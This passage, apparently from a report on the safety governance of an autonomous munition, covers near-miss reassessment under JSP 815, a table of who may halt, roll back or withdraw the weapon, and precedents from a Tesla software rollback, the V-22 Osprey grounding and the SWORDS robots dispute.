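Under *JSP 815 Element 7*, a fault, near miss or other safety concern should lead to a documented reassessment of the safety controls. Those doing it should ask what prevented a worse outcome, how reliable that protection was, and whether similar equipment has the same problem. If an operator stops the example munition from attacking a bus, the report should record whether the operator had ten seconds to spare or half a second. Users of other munitions with the same supplier's recogniser may also need a warning.

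Reports have to reach people outside the unit. In Britain, the project teams that buy equipment must report significant faults, accidents and near misses to a safety committee at Defence Equipment and Support, according to the Ministry of Defence. A project team may be the first to see that several brigades have the same problem, but only the duty holders can decide to accept the risk.

British rules call for procedures for recall and urgent safety advice, but a project team still has to work out who will act on which evidence. The following division of responsibilities would suit the example munition.

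| Action | Who orders it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop launches in one unit | The commander on the spot | Any suspected unsafe attack, or a munition that ignores a command |
| Return to the previous version | The duty holder, advised by the buying team and supplier | A new error that the previous version does not make |
| Restrict use everywhere | The duty holder | An indicator above its threshold, or a new decoy that resembles civilian vehicles |
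| Withdraw the munition | The duty holder or a more senior leader | A serious hazard in every available version, with no workable restriction |

A regulator can also halt use of the munition by withdrawing a certificate it needs. The commander on the scene must be able to stop launches without permission, because an unnecessary hour's pause is usually easier to recover from than a second attack on civilians. That may not be true during an enemy assault, when the commander must also weigh the danger to the unit.

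Going back to an earlier version is quick only if the army has prepared for it. Suppose 1,200 munitions sit in sealed tubes, and connecting each one and loading the old file takes ten minutes. One team would need 200 hours, while ten teams could finish in 20. The earlier version must still suit the conditions. If version 3 can't cope with the enemy's new decoys, or no longer runs properly on a replacement processor, returning to it would replace one untested combination with another. The team should keep the last approved version ready, include it in each month's replay and practise loading it.

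In October 2021 the carmaker Tesla released version 10.3 of its test software for automated driving, and some drivers reported false collision warnings and unexpected braking. The company returned cars to version 10.2 within about a day, issued a corrected version and then filed a recall covering 11,704 vehicles. It could act quickly because its cars are connected to the internet and their drivers complained at once. A munition in a crate has no such connection, and the people it endangers can't report a fault to the manufacturer.

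Documented military withdrawals mostly involve conventional faults. A V-22 Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight American airmen, and the US services grounded every Osprey the following week. They allowed flights again in March 2024, with new maintenance checks and operating limits. As with Ajax, visible harm to the forces' own people prompted the grounding. For a munition's recogniser, the triggers for withdrawal also have to include near misses and harm to people outside the forces.

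Poor records can leave basic facts in dispute. In 2008 the press reported that the US Army had pulled its armed SWORDS ground robots out of Iraq because their guns had moved without a command. The manufacturer and the Army then said that the robots were still there, and that the unintended movements had occurred in testing before the Army certified the robots for use. An incident record with a date, place, version and cause would have settled the matter and helped the next team building an armed robot know which faults to look for.
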